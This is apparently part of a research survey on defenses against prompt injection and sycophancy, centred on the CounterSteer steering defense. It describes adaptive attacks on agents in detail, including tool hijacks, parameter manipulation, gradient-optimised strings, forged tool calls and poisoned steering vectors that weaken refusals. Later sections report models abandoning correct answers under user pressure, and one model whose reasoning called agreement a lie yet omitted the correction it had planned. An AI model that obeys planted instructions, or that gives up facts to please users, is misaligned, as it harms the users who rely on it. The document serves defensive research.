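The rates in these studies are not a sound basis for ranking defenses. Nasr and colleagues warn against doing so, because they followed each defense's original test and chose the attack they expected to work best. In their study, adaptive attacks got past PIGuard 71% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 49% on GPT-5 Mini. In AutoDojo, the rates were 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini and 0.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5. The two studies used different models, attacker feedback and test cases. It is safer to compare each defense with an undefended agent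 under the same attack. By that standard, spotlighting gave almost no protection on Gemini 2.5 Pro and PIGuard gave some.

A filter that skilled attackers can beat may still be worth having if most attackers aren't skilled. Nasr and colleagues accept this, and their results support it. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard cut the success rate of the ready-made attack from 30% to zero and more than tripled the number of queries the search attack needed. Against GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded about half as often with PIGuard as with no defense.

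However, the Gemini agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it, because the filter also removed or blocked material the agent needed. An operator who accepts that loss to stop unskilled attackers should first check whether the model already stops them. GPT-5 Mini resisted every ready-made attack on its own, so adding PIGuard brought no benefit against those attacks and cut completed tasks from 72% to 54%.

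The gap between skilled and unskilled attackers is also narrowing. Ma and colleagues have released their program with a library of optimised texts, sorted by model and defense, so that others can test their systems. The same release would let someone with no skill start from attacks that already get past several filters.

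## Attacks on edits to a model's hidden states

None of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke edits hidden states. Such edits should arguably be harder to get around, because attackers work by writing text. They can contradict a system prompt, which is also text, but they can't change the vector that an operator adds halfway through the network.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *Antidistillation is Cheap* that an adversary doesn't control a model's activations through its input. Their paper is about stopping competitors from training copies of a model on its answers, which they do by steering the model into styles that are hard to learn from, such as dense jargon. They tested whether a prompt could undo this by telling the model to ignore any request for jargon and use plain English. The model complied when the jargon came from a system prompt, but not when it came from a steering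 vector. Their evidence is one pair of outputs, with no success rates, and the two outputs seem to answer different maths problems, one about babysitting wages and the other about saving for a wallet.

### Text determines the hidden states

A user can't remove the vector by asking, but the model computes its hidden states from the text it reads, so whoever writes the text influences what the vector is added to. Heyman and Vandeputte, cited in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), argue that prompting is itself a form of activation steering, and they trained edits that roughly reproduce the effect of an instruction.

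In *AdaSteer*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured how far text can move the hidden states. In three open models, they found the direction that separates harmful requests the model refuses from harmful requests it answers. Different kinds of jailbreak landed at different points along this direction. The edit strength needed to make the model refuse increased almost linearly with the prompt's distance from refusal. An attacker facing an edit of fixed strength could therefore look for a wording that lies further from refusal.

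Their own defense sets the steering strength separately for each prompt. Across seven known jailbreak methods, it raised the share of attacks that Qwen2.5-7B withstood from 41.4% to 91.7%. The test was static, so the attacks were not adapted to the defense. Like other conditional steering methods, it can also miss text that scores very low along the measured direction.

An example with invented numbers shows how such text could work. Suppose a model obeys planted text whenever p + q exceeds 1, where p is how far the hidden state lies along the direction the engineers found, and q is the strength of another feature that also leads to obedience. The edit subtracts 2 from p.

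- A wording with p = 2.5 and q = 0 scores 2.5 without the edit and 0.5 with it, so the edit blocks it.
- A wording with p = 0.2 and q = 3 scores 3.2 without the edit and 1.2 with it, so the model still obeys.

Subtracting 3 would block the second wording too, but the attacker could then use a wording with a q of 4, and every increase in the amount subtracted also disturbs how the model reads harmless documents. The attacker doesn't need to know that p and q exist, because keeping the wordings that work will lead them towards high q. Experiments would have to show whether real models have a usable q and how hard it is to find.

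### How CounterSteer works

*CounterSteer* (September 2026), by Mark Russinovich of Microsoft, is the most detailed attempt to answer whether edits to a model's hidden states hold against attackers who know about them. It describes a steering defense against prompt injection and Russinovich's own attacks on that defense. He notes that papers on the closest earlier methods had reported no tests in which an attacker who knew about the defense targeted an agent that uses tools.

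The attacker controls only what the tools return, such as emails and web pages. Russinovich separates two goals. In a *tool hijack*, the agent makes a call the user never asked for, such as sending an email to the attacker. In *parameter manipulation*, the agent makes the call the user wanted but with a value the attacker chose, such as sending the requested report to a different address.

He hypothesizes that when a model follows planted text, its hidden states over that text contain a signal that marks the text as an instruction. Removing the signal should stop the model from following the text but leave the content readable. An engineer runs the five-step method once for each model.

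1. Write planted instructions that differ in how much authority they claim, whose voice they use, what they ask for, and whether the user told the agent to follow the document. Record the hidden states and whether the model obeyed.
2. Compute a candidate direction at each layer as in basic steering, from the cases where the model obeyed and those where it resisted.
3. Rank the candidates on two checks. Separate parts of the data should give a similar direction, and the direction should still tell obedience from resistance at a level of claimed authority that the engineer left out.
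4. Test cause and effect. Subtracting the direction has to lower obedience and adding it has to raise obedience, in both cases without making the model stop acting. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding it raised attack success from 13.5% to 55.8%.
5. Recompute the direction from the full set of examples and search for layers and a strength that protect the agent without disabling it.

The fourth step matters because a direction can predict a behavior without controlling it. One candidate separated attacks cleanly, yet steering along it only lowered attack success from 30.3% to 29.9%. *Steering Role Confusion* (Zhang, Lee and Park, 2026), a blog post, describes an earlier attempt to steer against prompt injection, which also made no significant difference. The post's explanation is that the direction came from a classifier built to predict, and such a direction need not be the one that changes behavior.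 The study of sycophancy in attention heads had the same problem with its highly accurate whole-layer classifiers.

The edit itself is

h′ = ‖h‖ · (h − ασd̂) / ‖h − ασd̂‖

where d̂ and α are the unit-length direction and the strength, as before, and σ is the typical spread of hidden states along the direction. The fraction and the factor ‖h‖ restore the hidden state to its original length. For example, take a hidden state with only two numbers, (3, 4), which has length 5. Subtracting 3 along the first axis leaves (0, 4), and rescaling gives (0, 5). The edit has turned the state without making it longer or shorter.

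CounterSteer applies its edit at three layers to every token of every tool result while the model reads its input. It doesn't apply the edit to the user's messages or the model's own writing. Because the edit is always on, an attacker has no detector to fool, unlike with filters or conditional steering. The operator only has to know where each tool result begins and ends.

### Scores on fixed attacks

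Russinovich tested the defense on 180 of AgentDojo's 629 cases, using the benchmark's ready-made attacks. The last column gives the number of ordinary tasks completed with the defense on, as a share of the number completed without it.

| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success with CounterSteer | Ordinary tasks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
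| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

Across his own sets of single-turn attacks, the defense cut success rates from 21–100% to 0–17%. It did worst against a multi-turn version of the tool hijack on GLM-4.5-Air, where the success rate fell only from 94.8% to 78.1%.

On gpt-oss-20b, all 14 AgentDojo attacks that still succeeded against the defense came from tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow instructions in a document. Among the other 141 cases, attack success fell from 39.0% to zero. Russinovich considers obedience in the first group outside the defense's scope because the user authorised it. He drew this distinction after looking at the failures, though he applied it to every defense by the same mechanical rule. The distinction is sensible for understanding the mechanism, but people do tell assistants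 to follow instructions in documents, and attacks can still succeed when they do.

The edit harms performance on ordinary tasks somewhat more than the table shows. The 94.4% for gpt-oss-20b uses a grading rule that ignores unusual space and dash characters, which the model often produces. Under the benchmark's original grading, it is 85.2%. The edit can also impair reasoning about the text it covers. When Russinovich presented exam questions to gpt-oss-20b as if a tool had returned them, its score dropped from 81.0% to 70.2% on MMLU and from 67.2% to 52.0% on a test of following detailed instructions. Its performance on school mathematics was unaffected.

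It is also uncertain how much of the protection comes from the particular direction. On the data used for fitting, random directions of the same size produced attack success rates from 0 to 47.7%. On a separate set of attacks, the rate was 2.6% with the fitted direction and 19.1% with a matched random one. That difference is large but not statistically significant, because the comparison included only seven directions. Some of the effect may come from a general disturbance of the planted text. In the sycophancy experiments, a random push similarly made Llama less likely to abandon correct answers.

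### From blind rewriting to the exact vector

Russinovich assumed that the attacker knows the weights, the method, the layers and the strength, and he published the fitted vectors with the paper. He tested the defense against attackers who used more and more of this knowledge.

The first was AutoDojo, which rewrites planted text over six rounds according to how often it succeeds. CounterSteer cut AutoDojo's success rate from 67.3% to 17.5% on gpt-oss-20b and from 73.0% to 18.8% on Qwen3-30B. The table compares CounterSteer with other defenses. CachePrune deletes part of what the model has stored about untrusted text. AGRI runs a detector on the hidden states and, when the detector fires, starts the model's reasoning with prepared text. A dash means Russinovich didn't run the test.

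| Defense | AutoDojo success, gpt-oss-20b | AutoDojo success, Qwen3-30B | Ordinary tasks kept, gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 73.0% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 58.5% | – | 92.5% |
| PromptGuard-2 | 52.7% | 67.0% | 100% |
| Sandwiching | 48.9% | – | 88.2% |
| CachePrune | 30.5% | 55.8% | 88.7% |
| CounterSteer | 17.5% | 18.8% | 90.6% |
| PIGuard | 16.6% | 36.0% | 58.2% |
| SecAlign (retrained) | 16.0% | – | 90.4% |
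| Protect AI | 14.6% | – | 47.2% |
| AGRI | 14.3% | 41.1% | 78.0% |

The 90.6% for CounterSteer comes from a separate run that also tested rival defenses. On gpt-oss-20b, the inference-time defenses that do better against AutoDojo all reduce performance on ordinary tasks more than CounterSteer does, and the two also tested on Qwen3-30B lose much of their effect there. CounterSteer's result is good for a fix that adds no extra model calls and no measurable delay, but it does not extend to every model. On Llama-3.1-8B, CounterSteer lowered AutoDojo's success rate only from 37.7% to 30.7%, while CachePrune lowered it to 25.2%.

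On gpt-oss-20b, AutoDojo's starting texts alone succeeded against CounterSteer 14.7% of the time, and six rounds of rewriting by its optimizer added only 2.8 points. The defense may leave an optimizer little to exploit. It's also possible that six rounds are too few, or that the optimizer is searching the wrong kinds of text, since AutoDojo's attacker normally doesn't know which defense it faces. CounterSteer did worst on the banking tasks, where 45.8% of attacks succeeded. The successful text there was a false line on a bill, which contains no instruction for CounterSteer's edit to suppress.

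Russinovich next tried 24 wordings on each of 18 cases, varying the authority they claimed and the voice they used. A case counted as cracked if any of the 24 worked. With the edit in place, tool hijacks cracked 3 of 18 cases, and fewer than 1% of individual attempts succeeded. Parameter manipulation cracked 13 of 18, with 30.3% of attempts succeeding, compared with all 18 and 70.8% without any defense. The edit therefore more than halved the success rate of a single parameter manipulation attempt, but an attacker with 24 tries would still usually succeed.

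These wordings came from the same scheme Russinovich had used to fit the direction, so the 3 of 18 is a rather favorable estimate, because a real attacker wouldn't stay within that scheme. It also makes the 13 of 18 more worrying, because the defense failed on the kind of wordings it was built from.

The third attacker didn't have the steering vector but rebuilt it by rerunning the recipe on the public weights. The copy was almost identical to the original, with a cosine similarity of about 0.975, where 1 means the same direction. Keeping a steering vector secret therefore adds little protection if the method and the fitting data are public. The match would be looser with different fitting data. When Russinovich added 12 samples to the original 24, the similarity fell to about 0.9. The attacker then used gradients to optimize a 20-token string, appended to the planted instruction, against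 the rebuilt defense. None of the 12 attacks worked on the real defense, while 5 of the 12 worked on the undefended model.

Finally, Russinovich gave the attacker the exact vector and strength. The gradient attack achieved a tool hijack in 2 of 52 cases, which is consistent with a true rate as high as 13%. On its face, this is the strongest result in the paper because it means almost none of the protection against tool hijacks depended on secrecy.

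But the result shows robustness only if the attack was strong, and there is little sign that it was. The planted instruction already succeeded in 1 of the 52 cases without any optimized string. On the undefended model, adding the optimized strings reduced the number of successes from 26 to 22, though some loss is unsurprising because the attacker had optimized them for the defended model. The experiment includes no defense that this attack is known to break, so a low success rate could mean a robust defense or a poor search. The attack could also change only the added string, with one starting point per case. A person or a language model rewriting the whole message with access to the vector would have been a harder test.

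Russinovich likewise does not count the failure of his gradient attack on parameter manipulation as evidence of robustness. The attack gained nothing over plain instructions, a result that could be read as a near-perfect score. But the optimizer had tried to make the model issue the manipulated call immediately, and in all 306 real cases of parameter manipulation he checked, the model had reasoned first. A corrected version of the attack mostly failed to converge, and he does not count that as evidence of robustness either.

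He also replayed 2,018 texts that had succeeded in LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people attacked an email assistant. Some had beaten several levels of the contest, so there were 2,052 trials. Of these, 128 succeeded against undefended gpt-oss-20b and none against the defended version. The contestants wrote the texts for other models and other defenses, so this is a static test of CounterSteer, though with unusually good attacks. About 90% or more of the texts that still worked on an undefended model were forged conversation turns or tool calls, the kind of confusion that the direction targets.

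### Attacking the arithmetic of the edit

One attack is to write text that increases the length of the hidden-state vectors. This would weaken the edit, because a fixed subtraction turns a longer vector less. Subtracting 3 from the first number turned (3, 4) by about 37 degrees, but it turns (30, 40) by only about 3 degrees.

Modestly longer hidden states would make the edit much less effective. Weakening the edit by the equivalent of a 25% increase in their length raised the success rate of parameter manipulation on one set of attacks from 9.6% to 59.6%. At a very low strength, the defended agent was more vulnerable than the undefended one, at 92.3% compared with 80.8%. But Russinovich couldn't find text that lengthened the hidden states enough to weaken the edit. The best of his 14 constructions lengthened them by 0.6% across the instruction, and attack success didn't change. The argument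 that attackers can't touch activations is therefore partly right, because text determines the hidden states but not every hidden state is easy to produce with text.

He says he did not test the toy example's second wording, which is text optimized to have a low projection onto the steered direction while still making the model obey. This is the most obvious attack for someone who has the steering vector, and it resembles the attack that beat the noise-based image detector.

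Another gap is that the edit covers only tool results. An injection could get the model to repeat the planted instruction in its own reasoning, which the edit doesn't change. Russinovich built attacks that try this, but they rarely worked even without the defense, so the test couldn't show whether the defense stops them. The defense did stop the model from quoting the planted instruction, which happened in 7 of 24 cases without the defense and in none with it.

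### Why parameter manipulation gets through

Bland corrections, such as a note that a value has changed, were among the most effective wordings for parameter manipulation and worked as often as the best impersonation of an authority. The edit cut the success rate of instructions that claimed authority by 65 to 79%, but cut that of a bare instruction by only 34%. In the toy example's terms, the bland wordings seem to have a low p and a high q.

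Russinovich suggests instead that whether the model will use the attacker's value isn't yet determined when it reads the tool result. He trained simple classifiers on the hidden states to predict whether an attack would succeed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.527 over the planted text and between 0.82 and 0.90 at the point where the model writes the value into the tool call. In the transcripts, the model typically quotes the planted sentence in its reasoning before it adopts the value.

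The two explanations call for different repairs. If the bland wordings work through another feature of the planted text, an engineer might find that feature and subtract it too. If the decision forms later, no edit of this kind to the tool result will remove it. When Russinovich also steered the model while it wrote, attackers still succeeded in 11 of 18 cases, compared with 13 before. This weakly favors his explanation. He looked for signals that lie along a straight line, and the planted text may carry the information in another form.

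He recommends combining CounterSteer with a check outside the model that accepts a value only if it came from the user or a source the user named, but he did not test the combination.

### SecAlign held here and failed elsewhere

The same search was much less effective against SecAlign, which retrains the model to prefer the user's instruction over a planted one. It succeeded in 1 of 18 cases by parameter manipulation, compared with 13 for CounterSteer, and in none by tool hijack. The search attack of Nasr and colleagues succeeded against Meta SecAlign in 96% of cases, but the two results are compatible because the tests differed in almost every way.

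The two studies differed in both the model and the attacker's search. Meta SecAlign is a model that Meta trained and released, while Russinovich used the SecAlign method to retrain gpt-oss-20b on 8,640 pairs of good and bad responses. His attacker tried a fixed list of 24 wordings, whereas the attacker in the 2025 study could invent new ones over hundreds of queries.

Training coverage probably matters most. All 24 wordings came from families that Russinovich had included in SecAlign's training, though he held out the cases themselves. As he points out, this made the search close to a static test on familiar attacks for SecAlign. Against AutoDojo, which writes its own text, SecAlign's 16.0% was hardly better than CounterSteer's 17.5%.

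The 1 in 18 result shows that training can teach a model to ignore bland corrections it has practised on, which none of the inference-time fixes in that comparison achieved. Testing whether this holds for wordings outside the training set would require an open-ended search against both defenses on the same model.

### Who has tested CounterSteer

Russinovich designed CounterSteer, chose the attacks used to test it, and built his own versions of several rival defenses, including CachePrune and AGRI. As of early December 2026, no one else appears to have published an attack on CounterSteer. He released the vectors, data and attack programs, which others can use to try.

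He took more precautions than most inventors do, fixing the test procedure in advance and running each final test once. During development, a modified version of the defense beat the chosen one on every comparison. For example, one type of attack succeeded 6.3% of the time against the modified version and 12.6% against the chosen one. On the held-out test the order reversed, with attack success rates of 16.7% for the modified version and 4.2% for the chosen one. If he had relied only on development scores, he would have released the version that did worse on the held-out test.

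He lists many limitations. The edit needs access to the model's internals, so customers who reach a model through another company's service can't use it. It must be fitted separately to each new model. Text that a user pastes into the conversation passes through unedited. Two of the five models, Gemma-4-31B and GLM-4.5-Air, have not been tested against adaptive attacks, and nobody has run AutoDojo against the defense for more than six rounds. He describes his evaluation as replay and search rather than a live red team, in which people would attack the running system and adjust as they went.

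CounterSteer has so far greatly reduced tool hijacks, and reduced parameter manipulation without stopping it, under attacks designed by its inventor. Spotlighting and sandwiching did less against the same optimizer. But several image defenses also survived their inventors' adaptive attacks before outsiders broke them.

### Poisoned vectors and attackers with the weights

Attackers can also tamper with steering before the model runs. People share steering vectors and the example texts used to compute them, and an operator may use them without knowing who prepared them. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, June 2026) showed that someone can alter the examples so that the resulting vector also weakens the model's refusals. The vectors were meant for harmless purposes, such as making the model write in Spanish or in lower case.

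With the poisoned vectors, two small open models answered between 20% and 55% of harmful requests, depending on the model and the vector's advertised purpose. With clean vectors, the rate was below 11% in seven of the eight combinations and 25% in the eighth. The poisoned vectors generally did their advertised job about as well as the clean ones, so testing them on ordinary requests would not have revealed the problem. Recomputing the vector from the shared texts would not have helped either, because the attacker had changed those texts. Removing the part of the vector that interferes with refusal closed about 82% of the gap between poisoned and clean vectors without harming ordinary behavior.

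The 25% for a clean vector suggests that steering can cause problems even without an attacker. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that ordinary steering vectors reliably change how often jailbreaks succeed, with larger effects in larger models, and increase refusals of harmless requests. Removing the part that interferes with refusal helped but did not fully restore the model's original safety. Operators who add a vector to fix one fault should therefore test again for others, even if the vector comes from a trusted source.

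Attackers who run their own copy of a model can undo an edit and add their own. With that kind of control, Chen, Dong and Xie (2026) raised the average harmfulness score of models hardened against jailbreaks from 6% to 70% (*Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking*). Having the weights matters less in prompt injection because, as Russinovich points out, it doesn't give the attacker access to the tools or credentials of someone else's agent.

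## Experiments on sycophancy fixes: specificity and sustained pressure

Sycophancy scores are harder to interpret than prompt-injection scores. If a model agrees with users less often after a fix, it may be deferring less, or it may be agreeing less with everyone, including people who are right. Most static tests also press the model only once or twice, whereas a mistaken or determined user can keep going for an hour.

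### Steering that also reduces agreement with the truth

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) checked for the first problem by putting both sides of each question to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was prompted to act as a friend in a casual conversation. The user states a view, such as that cats are better than dogs, or its opposite in a separate conversation, and asks whether the model agrees. Agreeing with both views means the model is following the user, whereas agreeing with only one suggests something closer to a stable opinion. Llama agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, which a one-sided test would count as sycophancy, but it rejected the reverse claim about as often.

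The test covered 25 topics, and the model answered each statement 20 times. On seven topics, mostly matters of taste, it usually agreed with both sides, with agreement averaging 93%. On six topics with a clear scientific answer, it nearly always rejected the false statement and usually accepted the true one.

Buchan then built a basic steering vector by subtracting the average hidden state before an agreement from the average before a disagreement, and added it at layer 8. Agreement on the seven sycophantic topics fell by 89%. Agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 14% in the main comparison and by 20% in a breakdown by category. Both kinds of agreement started at almost the same level, so their starting levels don't explain why sycophantic agreement fell much more.

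A test that used only false statements would have missed the damage. The model already agreed with those less than 6% of the time, so steering left the rate unchanged. CoPE-Bench avoids the same oversight by including a condition in which the user insists on the right answer.

The hidden states contain information that could separate sycophantic agreement from factual agreement. Buchan found the main directions in which the hidden states varied before each kind of agreement and measured how much the two sets of directions overlapped. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), they scored about 0.15, while random splits of the same data averaged 0.32. But the steering vector was computed from all agreement lumped together and lay almost equally in both sets, so it makes no use of this difference.

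Rewording the prompt had a larger effect than steering. When Buchan removed the instruction to act as a friend and asked the questions neutrally, agreement on the sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5% without steering. Much of the agreement that the vector suppressed was therefore the model more or less following the instruction to act as a friend.

The vector also did more harm under the neutral prompt. At half the main strength, it cut agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%, compared with a 3% drop under the friendly prompt. An operator who applied such an edit to all users would most harm the answers to plain questions, where there was hardly any sycophancy to remove.

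These results come from one model, which Buchan ran in a compressed form. On Mistral-7B, the same method lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, a drop too small to test what else the method affected. More selective methods might do better on both models.

### A capitulation direction that disappeared

Giving up a correct answer under pressure does more harm than agreeing that cats are better than dogs. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a linear direction that predicts when a model will give up a correct answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B answered trivia questions, received one of four scripted challenges, and answered again. The challenges expressed bare doubt, claimed expertise, appealed to the user's feelings, or said that everyone else disagreed. Qwen replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 41.8% of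 episodes, and Llama did so in 43.1%. When the first answer was wrong, the challenges led Qwen to the right one only 12.5% of the time and Llama only 14.0%.

The researchers used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a score predicted whether the model would give in. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen episode in which the model gave in scores higher than a randomly chosen one in which it held firm, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A pilot on Qwen had 26 episodes of each kind, or 676 possible pairs. The candidate direction ordered about 550 of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.81.

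Aamir and Bin Adil computed this score on the same episodes they had used to find the direction, so it is weak evidence of a discovery. Each hidden state has 1,536 numbers, about 30 for every episode in the pilot. With that many numbers, some direction will separate almost any labelling of 52 episodes, even a random one. The score was also suspiciously similar at every layer, between 0.7 and 0.8.

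Cross-validation removes this advantage. The researchers set aside all the episodes from one question, computed the direction from the others, scored the episodes they had set aside, and repeated this for each question. They held out whole questions because several episodes about the same question are near-copies, and splitting them up would have meant testing the direction on near-copies of the episodes used to compute it. With cross-validation, the pilot's AUROC fell to 0.53.

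On the full samples of 355 episodes for Qwen and 313 for Llama, the best cross-validated AUROC at any layer was 0.582 for Qwen and 0.548 for Llama. The researchers shuffled the labels to estimate how high the procedure could score by chance, and set thresholds of 0.574 for Qwen and 0.581 for Llama. Qwen may therefore carry a faint signal, while Llama's score is no better than chance. Neither score came near 0.70, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for a direction worth steering with.

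As a control, they used the same procedure to find a direction for whether the prompt contained a challenge at all. It scored 1.000 in both models, which rules out a broken procedure. But prompts with a challenge are easy to distinguish because they are longer and laid out differently, so this score doesn't show that the procedure would find a subtle direction if one existed.

Aamir and Bin Adil also found a scoring problem that affects any fix. A program that searched the model's reply for the right answer missed many capitulations, because a reply such as "it's not Mars, it's Venus" still contains the right answer, "Mars". Compared with a language model that judged the final answer, the program underestimated capitulation by 18 percentage points for Qwen and 24 for Llama.

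### Why steering attention heads can still work

The null result can be consistent with the earlier success at steering selected attention heads, which halved the rate at which Llama-3.2-3B abandoned correct answers. Aamir and Bin Adil examined the hidden state just before the reply, where the outputs of all the heads are already added together, so a signal in a few heads could be lost among the rest. Directions for whole layers also steered poorly in the head-level study. The new study used smaller models and never tried steering, because its rules allowed that only if a direction passed the 0.70 bar. It therefore shows that capitulation is hard to predict at that point, but doesn't rule out that an edit there could prevent it.

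Buchan offers a competing explanation for why steering affects both kinds of agreement. The two may begin alike and diverge only as the model writes its reply, since each word influences the next. If so, editing individual heads at one layer wouldn't separate them either. If the signal is instead diluted in the total, head-level edits should be able to target sycophancy alone. Running the two-sided test on head-level steering would help decide between these explanations.

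A third possibility is that there is no separate sycophancy signal to subtract. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 400 exam questions along with arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer. Llama adopted the wrong answer 76% of the time. Their edits to its hidden states suggested that pressure suppresses features the model uses in ordinary reasoning and does not switch on a dedicated mechanism for giving in. They studied pressure from other models, so the result may not hold for pressure from a single user. If it does, a fix would have to restore the suppressed features.

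In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) ran Gemma 2 2B on each question without the user's opinion, saved the hidden states, and copied them into a run that included the opinion. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally and 65% when only one layer was copied. This suggests that restoring the whole internal state can work much better than one edit at one layer, but the method needs a version of every question without the user's opinion, which an operator seldom has.

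### Why an unspecific edit can't simply be made stronger

An operator whose users push harder than expected will want to increase the strength of the fix, but Buchan found that doing so also made the model's answers worse. When the strength rose from 1 to 2, the model's agreement with sycophantic statements fell from 33% to 9%, and its agreement with true ones fell from 78% to 72%. At a strength of 4, nearly a third or more of the replies were unusable.

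When an edit suppresses true agreement as well as deference, the operator can strengthen it only until it causes more wrong denials than they will accept. A user can get past the edit by finding a form of pressure that only a stronger one would offset, even without knowing that limit. Any margin the operator adds exposes everyone who asks an ordinary question to more wrong denials. If the edit acted only on deference, the operator could make it strong enough to withstand any pressure they foresaw without other users noticing.

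A gate that applies the edit only when it detects pressure would leave those ordinary questions unaffected. But it would also turn the edit on when a user who is right insists. Attackers could try to evade the gate, as they can with other conditional defenses.

### Twenty-five turns with a persistent user

The experiments on specificity each used only one statement or one challenge. To find out how much such short tests miss, Tang, Wei and colleagues (*SPINE*, 2026) had a language model play a mistaken user who keeps insisting they are right. None of the models tested had an added fix, so the results show the problem a fix would have to solve.

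Each conversation starts with a question that assumes something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. After every reply, a simulated user, played by Claude Sonnet 5, picks one of 24 tactics (23 kinds of fallacy, plus plain disagreement) and writes a new one-sentence challenge. The simulated user can't see the model's reasoning or scores, and it may not concede or pretend to agree. Claude Sonnet 5 also judges each reply on a scale from 4 (firmly holds the correct position) to 0 (collapse). A reply counts as a collapse only if the model asserts the false claim in its own voice and without conditions. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 88 of 100 sampled replies.

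The researchers used 100 questions with false factual premises and 100 advice requests based on stereotypes. The table gives the share that ended in collapse for the four commercial models.

| Model | False premises, within 5 turns | False premises, within 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 5 turns | Stereotypes, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
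| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

Including two small Olmo models that were also post-trained, collapse rates ranged from 0% to 57% within 5 turns and from 20% to 97% within 25. GPT-5.6 Terra's collapse rate on stereotypes was 0% within 5 turns and 20% within 25, so a five-turn test would have missed its collapses.

Some collapses in these figures are not sycophancy, because the researchers counted a collapse at turn 1 whenever a model's first answer lacked the correct position. For the commercial models, this happened on only 2 to 8 of the 100 factual questions and on none of the stereotypes. But it accounts for most of the 57%. Each of the two Olmo models behind that figure failed to give the correct position in its first answer to 37 questions, and gave in on 20 of the other 63, or 32%.

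Tang and colleagues think the models resisted stereotypes better because safety training penalises endorsing them, while no similar training teaches a model to defend a fact against a persistent user. The strict definition of collapse also leaves out some bad replies. For example, one reply declined to say that everyone in a country was a thief but advised the traveller to act as though they were. It didn't count as a collapse, even though the judge gave it only 1 out of 4.

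The researchers compared the simulated user, which adapts to the model's replies, with pre-written scripts to measure how much adapting matters. Both used the 100 false premises, and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered.

| Simulated user | Collapse within 5 turns | Collapse within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Adapts, 24 tactics | 50% | 92% |
| Adapts, 24 tactics, weaker model | 46% | 75% |
| Adapts, 4 tactics | 33% | 81% |
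| Fixed scripts | 20% | not run |

The headline comparison of 50% against 20% combines two changes, because the simulated user responds to each reply and also has many more tactics to choose from. The version with four tactics is a fairer comparison with the scripts, and it suggests that adapting to replies accounts for 13 of the 30 points. With 100 questions and one model, a 13-point gap is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce. The scripts ended after five turns, so nobody knows whether they would have caught up by turn 25.

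The model's position weakened in 44% of the turns that used emotional appeals, compared with 20% for faulty logic and 22% for plain disagreement. Emotional appeals may not be the most effective tactic, though, because the simulated user chose when to use each tactic and may have saved them for moments when the model's position was already weakening. The most effective tactic also varies between models. Aamir and Bin Adil found that bare doubt worked better than an emotional appeal on Qwen and worse on Llama, and both differences were statistically significant.

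The researchers could read the reasoning before the reply in four of the models. The correct position still appeared there in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed, depending on the model and the type of question. In one case the reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply omitted the correction. A fix that only helps the model find the right answer would not prevent failures like these.

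People who are wrong about traffic lights seldom produce 24 fresh arguments, so these rates don't estimate how often models collapse in everyday use. They are closer to what a stubborn person with plenty of ideas could achieve. Someone deliberately trying to make the model agree could succeed more often, since they can also pretend to agree with it or start a new conversation.

### Judges and fresh conversations

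Language models increasingly grade texts, and the people whose texts they grade have a reason to dispute the verdicts. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta tested nine models as judges on 14 tasks, such as deciding whether a reply is safe or whether an AI wrote a passage. They added no fix to these models either. After each verdict, the judge faced either up to ten turns of scripted challenges or a second language model that read its replies and argued for the opposite verdict.

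Averaged over the nine judges, the adaptive persuader changed between 62% and 91% of verdicts, depending on the task. The strongest script, a false claim that independent reviewers all disagreed, changed between 19% and 71%. A separate count of verdicts that differed from the original at the tenth turn is lower for the persuader, at 54.5% on yes-or-no scales and 44.5% on five-point scales. The difference may come from judges that changed back, or from counting a verdict as changed if any of three persuaders succeeded.

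The persuader wouldn't have stood out in a short test. On the first turn, the false consensus changed about 27% of verdicts and the persuader about 20%, no more than a mild expression of doubt did. The scripts had little further effect after a few turns, but the persuader kept winning over more judges until the end. The correlation between the items that changed under the persuader and those that changed under any script was only 0.33 to 0.40, so withstanding the scripts is weak evidence of withstanding the persuader.

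The researchers chose borderline items, which tend to exaggerate instability. On an ordinary sample from one of the tasks, the scripts changed verdicts 5 to 13 percentage points less often, but the persuader changed them just as often as it did on the borderline items.

Where the right verdict was known, 70% of the changes under the persuader moved away from it, compared with 56 to 63% under the scripts. The researchers conclude that pressure overpowers accurate reassessment, but the figure may not support that. On a yes-or-no task, any change turns a right verdict wrong or a wrong one right, so if a judge starts out right 70% of the time and changes verdicts at random, 70% of the changes will be for the worse. The changes are harmful either way, but that harm could occur even if the persuader were no better at overturning right verdicts than wrong ones.

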